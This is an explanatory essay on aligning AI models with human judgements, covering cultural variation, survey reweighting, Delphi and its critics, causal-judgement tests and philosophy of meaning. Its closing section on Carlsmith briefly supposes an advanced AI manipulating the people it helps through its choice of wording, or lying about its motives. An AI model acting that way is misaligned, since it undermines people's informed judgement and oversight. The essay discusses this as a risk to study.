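Philosophers have tested whether people in different cultures apply the concepts of reference and knowledge in the same way. Many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he invented the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind came up with them first. When these people say "Peano", are they talking about Peano, or about Dedekind, who fits what they believe? In experiments with invented stories of this kind, Westerners were more likely than East Asians to say that the speaker means the person who bears the name. In *What is in a name?*, Li, Liu and colleagues describe the difference as systematic.

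It's less clear that the groups differ in their concept of reference. Critics found that the original question was ambiguous and that the ambiguity affected Westerners' answers. A later comparison of Norwegians and Bangladeshis also found a cultural difference, but nearly everyone who did not choose the bearer of the name answered as if they were considering whom the speaker had in mind. A model trained on such answers might learn how people in each group read the question as well as how they use the concept.

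The differences are much smaller for judgements about knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is. They call this a Gettier case. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* cites research showing that people's judgements about these cases vary only negligibly between demographic groups. The wording and order of the stories have small to moderate effects, so a careless rewording could change the answers more than recruiting in another country would.

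An American sample may therefore be good enough for "know" but a poor guide to how people elsewhere understand names. There is no general rule for which concepts will differ, so researchers have to check each concept they care about.

### Which group does a trained model resemble?

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that training Qwen on Chinese word associations moved its survey answers towards those of Chinese respondents. However, a model could move away from American answers without learning anything specifically Chinese. Comparing it with respondents from a third country, such as Japan or India, would help to show whether this happened, but they did not do this.

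Nobody seems to have tested whether models trained on the THINGS or Lancaster data resemble some groups of people more than others. The Lancaster team published every individual rating, so researchers should be able to compare a trained model with the younger and older raters.

### Reweighting the answers

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether a tomato is a vegetable. Eighty belong to group A, and 72 of those (90%) say yes. The other 20 belong to group B, and six of those (30%) say yes. Overall, 78% say yes. But if the two groups are equally large in the population, the best estimate for the population is 60%, halfway between 90% and 30%.

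Survey researchers make this correction by giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Each member of group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each member of group B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The "yes" answers then add up to 72 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 60, out of a total weight of 100.

The same weights can go into the training loss:

loss = −Σ wᵢ log q(answerᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

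Here wᵢ is the weight of person i, and q is the model's probability for the answer that person gave. The loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. Alternatively, the researcher can put every answer from group B into the training data four times. This gives 72 + 24 = 96 "yes" answers out of 160, which is also 60%.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the copying method with simulated annotators. They took 3,000 tweets that people had judged to be offensive or not, and imagined a population of two equal groups. One group was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on different mixtures of the two groups' answers.

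When the less easily offended group supplied two-thirds or more of the answers, the model's probabilities were further from the population's, and the error grew with the gap between the groups. Duplicating the other group's answers reduced the error to about the level of a balanced sample. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions was about the same for every mixture, because a skewed sample can change the probabilities without changing the majority answer. In the tomato example, "yes" is the majority answer at both 78% and 60%, so a researcher who checks only the majority answer can easily miss the skew.

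For hate speech, which annotators reported much less often, copying helped only on tweets that had divided them fairly evenly. The simulation was also an easier test than real data would be, because Eckman and colleagues knew every annotator's group and deleted annotators at random, so those who remained were typical of their group.

### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample, because there are no answers to weight. For example, weighting the Lancaster norms can't show how people rate words in Mandarin, because every rater had English as a first language and rated English words. A researcher could assume that the missing group resembles one in the sample, but couldn't test that assumption with the same data.

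Small groups produce noisy estimates. In the tomato example, group B's figure of 30% comes from 20 people, so its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 10 percentage points. Weighting raises the standard error of the overall figure from about 3.4 points to 5.4, but it is worthwhile here because it also removes a bias of 18 points.

The trade-off can be much worse for real norms. Words in the Lancaster norms have about 18 or 19 raters each. Suppose a word has 18, and only two of them come from a group that makes up half the population. Weighting the ratings to match the population gives each of those two a quarter of the total weight. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 0, the word's weighted average would be 1.25 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale.

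Training on thousands of words can average out some of this noise, as long as different members of the group rated different words. If the same two people rated every word, the model would learn those two people's habits instead of the group's.

Weighting on several traits at once makes the groups smaller still. Five age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and ten regions make 400 combinations. Even if the 3,500 Lancaster raters were spread evenly, each combination would have fewer than nine across the whole project, and most would have none for a given word. Survey researchers often match the total for each trait separately instead, which needs fewer people but can get particular combinations wrong.

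Weights also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. THINGS can't be weighted by country because the researchers never asked participants for theirs. The usual demographic questions also miss some of what makes people's ratings differ. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), the study by Eve Fleisig and others mentioned earlier, predicted how individual people would rate possibly offensive texts. The average error was 0.87 points when the model had only the text, 0.77 when it also had the rater's demographic details, and 0.69 when it had the rater's survey answers too. A researcher who wanted to weight by such answers would also need to know how common each one is in the population, and a census rarely covers attitudes.

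Some relevant traits are hard to anticipate. Fu and colleagues found that speakers from places with similar climates rated concepts more similarly, even after accounting for culture, geography and the history of their languages. Few people collecting word ratings would have thought to consider climate. With only eight languages, though, the result could easily reflect something else that varies with climate.

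Finally, the members of a group who take part may be unlike those who don't. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* compared how people in 15 countries perceive rhythm. In the non-Western countries, university students and online participants resembled Americans substantially more than non-students recruited in person did. Word ratings could well have the same problem, although rhythm isn't a concept in the sense used here. Suppose the 20 members of group B in the tomato example signed up online, and only 10% of group B as a whole would say yes. The true figure for the population is then 50%, but weighting still gives 60%.

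### Wider recruitment

If a group is missing from the data, the only real remedy is to collect answers from its members, which is expensive on a large scale. The Lancaster researchers paid $2.75 for each completed list of sensory ratings and $2.25 for each list of movement ratings, or roughly $80,000 in total. Repeating the project for ten populations would cost about $800,000 in payments to raters alone, and the rhythm study suggests that online recruitment might still miss the people whose answers differ most.

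A cheaper approach is to have each group first rate a few hundred words, including some that the groups seem likely to rate differently, such as "red" and "anger". Researchers could then collect more ratings only for the kinds of words on which the groups disagree. If most of the variance is shared, as in Fu and colleagues' data, they would avoid paying many times for nearly the same answers.

### Separate adapters for each culture

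Liu and colleagues recommend training a separate adapter for each culture, using it only in that culture's setting, and using the original model everywhere else. They cite earlier work that found a single model for all cultures was often less effective than tailored ones, because knowledge from different cultures can conflict. For example, a model can't give the American and Chinese associations with "red" in the right settings without some clue about who is asking.

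Either an adapter or the prompt can supply that clue. Suh and colleagues named each group in the prompt, and their models improved even on groups that were not in the training data. A single model can apply what it learns from one group to others, which should help groups with few respondents. But nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on judgements about concepts.

Separate adapters also require someone to decide how to divide people into cultures. Liu and colleagues use a country's main language as a stand-in for its culture. If software chose the adapter by language alone, it would give a Mandarin speaker in Singapore the same adapter as one in Beijing, and an English speaker in Lagos the same adapter as an American.

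The main objection is that culture-specific training could reinforce stereotypes. A model might give every Chinese user the typical Chinese answer, or an exaggerated version of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that a general-purpose model isn't neutral either, because it often falls back on the norms of the English-speaking majority. They cite a model that suggested drinking wine after Maghrib, the Muslim evening prayer. They propose safeguards, such as letting users opt in and checking answers for stereotypes, but did not test them.

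The reply is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that adapters avoid stereotypes. Researchers can test for this by checking whether an adapted model gives a group's most common answer more often than the group's own members do. Liu and colleagues' five example questions give mixed results. After training on Chinese associations, Qwen overshot on the bribery question mentioned earlier. On belief in God, heaven and life after death, it moved towards the Chinese answers but stopped short of them. Its probability of answering "yes" on life after death fell from 90% to 36%, while 12% of Chinese respondents said "yes".

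Training on the full distribution of a group's answers should reduce this kind of exaggeration. Letting people choose their own adapter would be better than having the software choose one based on their name or apparent ethnicity, since these are poor guides to how someone uses words.

### Stating the population

Before calculating any weights, a researcher has to name the population that the model is meant to match, which takes almost no effort. In the tomato example, the right target is 78% for a population in which group A makes up 80%, and 60% for one that is evenly split. Without a stated population, a researcher can't tell whether a model that matches the first figure is better than one that matches the second.

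A claim that a model matches human judgements should state the country, language and age of the people who gave those judgements, and the years in which the data were collected. A claim to match "American native speakers of English, mostly graduates, 2011 to 2018" is fairly narrow, but other researchers can test it by recruiting new people who fit the description. They can't do this if the model is only said to match "people".

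The right population also depends on the model's purpose. Americans are suitable judges for the insurance stories if the model will help interpret policies sold in the US. For a policy sold in India, the relevant readers are Indian policyholders, even if the policy is in English.

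## Is the common answer the right one to learn?

Even a perfectly representative sample records only what people say, and people can be wrong. If most of them make the same mistake, a model trained on their answers will learn it. Researchers have tried training on the most common moral judgements at a very large scale, and the attempt drew a lot of criticism.

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online. Users typed in an act, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi replied with a short verdict, such as "it's good". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers fine-tuned a model with 11 billion weights on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday acts assembled from four older datasets. ("Norm" here means a social or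 moral rule, not a table of ratings.) Most of the people who made the judgements were educated, white online workers in the US. The 1.7 million also includes variants that the researchers generated. From "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for example, they made "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with disagreement as the right answer.

Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of held-out examples, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without worked examples. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt, so adding them closed about 70% of its gap to Delphi. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data, and the rest added about six points. This resembles the results on ratings of touch and smell, where the model seemed to learn mostly how people answer and little about the words. The 92.8% may also be easier to reach than it sounds. It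 appears to be the share of 1,000 answers that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible, and people can find several answers to the same question plausible.

Delphi often adjusted sensibly to context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But it also made strange mistakes. An earlier version of the research paper, *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), lists some of them. Delphi approved of practising the drums at 12:15 pm but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but said that torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay". It also said genocide was okay if it created jobs.

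The researchers also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers failed to agree with 1.3% of the statements, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the failures may therefore describe how unfairly people are treated, not how they should be treated, though the researchers counted them all as bias.

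More training data of the same kind could fix some of these failures but not others. Hardly any annotator would approve of genocide for the sake of jobs, so a better predictor of annotators would get that case right. But if the annotators share a prejudice against homeless people, a better predictor will reproduce it more accurately.

### Opinions and verdicts

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model like Delphi turns its annotators' opinions into verdicts. At best, it reproduces the results of a poll of the same population at the same time. But it outputs "it's wrong", a claim about how people ought to act, rather than "most annotators disapprove".

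Talat and colleagues call the mistake of treating the average judgement as the right one "the tyranny of the mean". When a crowd at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight, which could be checked by weighing the ox. Nobody can check the average moral judgement in this way. Discrimination against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas most people hold anti-Roma views. A model trained on their judgements could learn those views, and its accuracy score would go up. Talat and colleagues add that moral views improve through open disagreement, as they did on slavery, and that a model which gives the average view leaves people no way to argue with it.

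They also point out that many of the judgements aren't moral. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is advice about health. A model that learns "bad" from a mixture of health advice, religious rules and etiquette may match the word's everyday use quite well without having a separate concept of moral wrongness.

*Can machines learn morality?* replies that its model, Delphi, only describes what people believe. The World Values Survey also reports what most people in a country think, and its organisers don't endorse those views by reporting them. Moving from "most people think so" to "everyone should think so" would take a further argument. The paper doesn't offer one and doesn't endorse using Delphi to make decisions.

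This is a good defence of collecting the data but a weaker defence of how Delphi answers. A survey might report that 70% of respondents disapprove of an act, but Delphi gives only a verdict, so a user can't tell whether 51% or 99% of people would agree with it. Giving the percentage instead would remove much of the objection. The researchers also departed from pure description when they tested the model, because they treated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as correct whatever the annotators thought. They acknowledge this, and it was surely sensible, but it means that they too wanted something other than the common answer. Olson makes a similar point in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, arguing that a purely descriptive model gives ethical answers only if its data happens to lead to them.

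Jiang and colleagues tried to correct Delphi in two ways. First, they retrained it with about 200,000 more answers, many of them to questions about race, gender and other identities, which reduced its failures on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined it with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given "mass genocide for greater good", the combined system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase and on its parts, adds the verdicts that follow from the rules, and looks for the answer that best fits them all. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on provocative questions from the online demo and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Some loss on the Norm Bank is unavoidable, because it scores answers by their match with the crowd's, and the rules sometimes change an answer that matched.

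Using rules was a change of direction. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* had criticised the original paper for dismissing ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic".

Delphi's lead author, Jiang, later criticised averaging too. In a joint talk with Talat, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023), Jiang pointed out that averaging makes a lie to protect a friend's feelings, which people disagree about, look as neutral as wearing a blue shirt, which nobody minds. A later model, Kaleido, lists the considerations on each side and leaves the verdict to the user. For speeding to get one's wife to a hospital, the list includes her well-being in favour and other people's safety against. Kaleido learned from lists that GPT-4 wrote for 31,000 situations, so people mainly checked the lists, and they judged 91% to be correct.

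### The reasons behind an answer

A model can also give the common answer for reasons that people would reject. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether the models' judgements match people's. Comparing judgements in this way reveals little about what the models base theirs on.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, went further, using 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these, 144 are about whether someone or something caused an outcome, and 62 are about whether an act was morally permissible. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up, and the horse breaks. It took the weight of both children to break it, but people tend to say that Billy caused the damage, because he broke a rule. The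 psychologists who wrote the stories deliberately varied factors such as whether someone broke a rule or knew what would happen, and whether the harm was a means to an end or a side effect.

For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. Nie and colleagues counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% said yes, then checked how often each model's answer fell in the same class as people's (yes, no or ambiguous). GPT-4 did best, with 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. Delphi scored 22.6% on the moral stories. These are poor results. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories, because people were split on 29 of the 62. Delphi had learned mostly from everyday acts on which people broadly agree, which probably prepared it badly for dilemmas.

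The researchers calculated each factor's average effect on the probability of a "yes". Suppose people say that someone caused the harm in 70% of cases where that person broke a rule and in 40% of cases where they didn't. The effect of breaking a rule is then 30 percentage points. The models weighted the factors quite differently from people, even though newer models matched people's answers more often overall. All of these models are now old, but the method would be just as useful for testing a newly fine-tuned one. Two models could be equally accurate on familiar stories even if rule-breaking shifts one model's probability of a "yes" by 30 points and has no effect on the other's. The model that weights the factors more like people do is more likely to match their answers on a new story.

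Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built the factors into a system instead of relying on a model to learn them. A language model reads the story and records which events happened, in what order, who broke a norm and who acted knowingly. A fixed procedure then works out the answer. It relies partly on a formal definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if both occurred, X contains nothing superfluous, and there is a different value x′ for which:

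[X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

This means that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while some other facts, W, stayed as they actually were (w*). Suppose Ann and Ben both throw stones at a bottle, and Ann's hits first and shatters it. Without her throw, Ben's stone would have shattered it anyway, so if we only imagine removing her throw, we would wrongly conclude that it was not a cause. But Ben's stone never actually touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Ann's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw was a cause.

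This definition often picks out more causes than people do, so the procedure also considers norms and intentions. In one of the test stories, Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory, but she forgets to oil one. Kate, who works in human resources but knows how to oil the machines, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Either of them could have prevented this, so both omissions meet the definition. The procedure counts Kate's omission as a cause because she knowingly left the machine without oil, although oiling it wasn't her responsibility. The recorded human answer is also that Kate caused the breakdown.

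Zhang and colleagues report that their system consistently improved the match with people, but their test favours it. Of the 1,093 stories, 930 are GPT-4o's rewrites of other stories in the set and keep the original answers. The researchers used the procedure itself to check that every rewritten story led to the expected answer, so a model that records the facts of a rewritten story correctly will answer it correctly. New stories with fresh human answers would be a fairer test.

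Even if a system matched people perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether people are right about Billy. They may be confusing what caused the damage with who deserves the blame. Or blame may be part of what the word "cause" means, in which case they are not making a mistake. Which explanation is right depends on what makes any use of a word correct.

### Can most people misapply a word?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that most speakers can be wrong about what a word applies to. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but still meant elms by "elm", because he relied on other speakers who could tell the difference. In the same way, most people rely on chemists to tell what is gold. If 90% of a crowd called a lump of pyrite "gold", they would be applying their own word incorrectly.

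Tyler Burge extended this argument to people who only partly understand a word, using the arthritis example from the start. When a doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, a patient who complained of arthritis in the thigh normally accepts the correction rather than claiming to have meant something else by the word. The patient was trying to use the shared word, whose meaning experts know better. On this view, a crowd's answers are evidence of what people believe, and the training labels should come from experts.

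Saul Kripke raised a more general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Nothing in their past answers shows whether they should now say that 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5. The 256 rules that fit the same 12 foods are a small version of this problem. Kripke argues that a disposition to answer 125 can't be what makes them mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115, which is a wrong answer to an addition problem, not the right answer to some other problem. What people mean determines what they should say, which can differ from what they will say.

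In Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, we call an answer right or wrong as members of a community who check and correct each other, but the right answer isn't defined as whatever most members would say. Human judgement data mostly record what people are disposed to say in a few seconds. If Kripke is right, predicting those answers perfectly isn't the same as using the concept correctly. Researchers could get closer to correct use by also recording which answers people withdraw when someone challenges them.

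Conceptual engineers go further and argue that some usage should change even when everybody follows it. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir's *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* divides the work into finding out what people's concepts are, deciding which would be better, and getting people to adopt the better ones. It applies this to the examples people consider typical of a concept, as well as to the concept's definition. Someone can know that men can be nurses and still picture a nurse as a woman. ChatGPT has shown the same association, tending to read "she" as the nurse rather than the doctor even when that makes little sense in the sentence. A model trained to match people's ideas of a typical nurse would probably keep this association.

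Rudolph and colleagues also point out that a model left alone may exaggerate a bias instead of just copying it. This reason to intervene should persuade even someone who is happy for a model to copy people. In one collection of images, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on the collection increased the disparity to 68%. Rudolph and colleagues hope that corrected models will spread better usage, but the same influence could spread a developer's poor choices. They accept that technical methods can't settle which biases to remove, and that designers have to make moral choices.

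The opposing view is that, for many everyday concepts, usage determines what is correct. No scientist could discover that sofas had been chairs all along if competent speakers who knew everything about sofas still refused to call them chairs. On this view, an individual can still mistake a sofa for a chair in bad light, and most people can be wrong because they have the facts wrong, but careful, well-informed speakers could not all be wrong about such a word. A good sample of considered judgements is therefore the right training data, and where those judgements are split, the response distribution is the complete answer.

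### Fish, planets and rape

The table applies these views to three questions.

| View | Is a whale a fish? | Is Pluto a planet? | Could a husband rape his wife, as people used the word in 1900? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts decide | No | No, since 2006 | Not according to most jurists then |
| Correctness can differ from what people say | No, and those who say yes would accept correction | Depends on the standard people mean to follow | Perhaps yes, if people were misapplying their own standard |
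| Some usage should change | No reason to change it | Astronomers had reason to change it | People had strong reason to change it |
| Usage decides | No, today | Depends on the speakers | No, if most people then denied it |

"Fish" is an easy case because ordinary and expert views now agree, though they haven't always. In 1818, a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil under an inspection law, despite a leading naturalist's testimony that whales are not fish. Usage has since moved closer to that of experts, but not in every respect. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so a complete evolutionary group containing all fish would also include cows, yet people don't call cows fish. People apparently defer to biologists on "fish" only up to a point, and a researcher can use ordinary people's judgements with a few expert corrections.

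Deference explains why schoolbooks changed after astronomers voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, but not what made the vote correct. Astronomers had found other bodies like Pluto and had to choose between admitting more planets and dropping one, so they were at least partly choosing a concept rather than discovering a fact about Pluto. Rudolph and colleagues therefore treat the change as conceptual engineering. Someone who called Pluto a planet in 1990 wasn't making a mistake, but a model trained on judgements from 1990 would now be out of date, so expert labels for technical words need to be dated.

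"Rape" is the hardest case both for following common usage and for deferring to experts. Rudolph and colleagues describe how activists in the 19th and 20th centuries fought for a concept that included assault by a spouse. Legal experts were no better a guide than the public, since English law had long exempted husbands and its highest court rejected the exemption only in 1991. One could say that the activists changed the concept, or that forced sex within marriage had always been rape and people had failed to see it. On either account, training a model on the common answer of 1900 would have taught it the terrible view that a husband could not rape his wife. Today's common answer is much better, largely because people argued against the old one. A model that only matches current usage can't contribute to further arguments of that kind.

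The three words need different training data. For most everyday words, the distribution of ordinary people's answers is a reasonable target. Technical words need expert labels marked with their dates. For moral words, a model should be able to report what people think, but its developers have to decide separately what it should treat as right, and should say that they have done so.

### Cases that nobody has judged

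All these approaches need human judgements of cases at least somewhat like the new one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that advanced AI systems will often have to extend human concepts far beyond such cases. Philosophers do this when they test a definition of knowledge on someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and adjust their principles and intuitions until the two fit together. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, especially in ethics, but people can still care that it happens in a way they would endorse. Carlsmith expects very capable systems to know how people would extend a concept, but thinks it will be harder to get the systems to extend it that way.

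The main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, while emotional rhetoric may or may not. Existing judgements concern dealings between people, who can only roughly predict how a listener will react. A far more capable system might predict the reaction to every possible wording, so even when explaining something honestly, it would be choosing what the listener ends up believing. The system can't always ask people whether this is acceptable, because they may not understand the situation or there may be no time. And if their answer depends on how the question is worded, the system determines the answer by choosing the wording.

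A model that simulates a human judge would do especially badly at recognising manipulation, because people who have fallen for it often don't know they have. Carlsmith suggests training on high-quality examples of people extending a concept to a real new case, and studying how models generalise from them. For manipulation, researchers could show people a sales pitch, ask whether it was fair, then explain how it worked on them and ask again. The second answer would probably be better to train on.

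Carlsmith thinks an AI system's concepts don't have to match people's exactly. Two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and so could a system with a somewhat inhuman version, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". Some dangerous acts, such as killing everyone or lying about one's motives, are easy to recognise as unacceptable without subtle philosophy. Many borderline cases also matter little; for example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. Differences between concepts also matter less if a system treats honesty as a limit on its actions rather than something to maximise, since extreme optimisation tends to lead to strange cases. The preceding essay in the series, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, concedes that less human-like motivations make it harder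 to ensure that a system stays safe in new situations.

A close match matters most when a case is both borderline and important, as with manipulation. Carlsmith's general plan is to first build systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then use them to help with subtler concepts. But those systems may already be able to manipulate the people they help, so Carlsmith worries that the concept of manipulation can't be left until then.

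A reader commenting on the essay argues that philosophers disagree so much that many must be wrong, so developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range. A model can reproduce the range for "vegetable" by matching the distribution of people's responses, but a system still has to decide whether to send a message that 40% of people would call manipulative.
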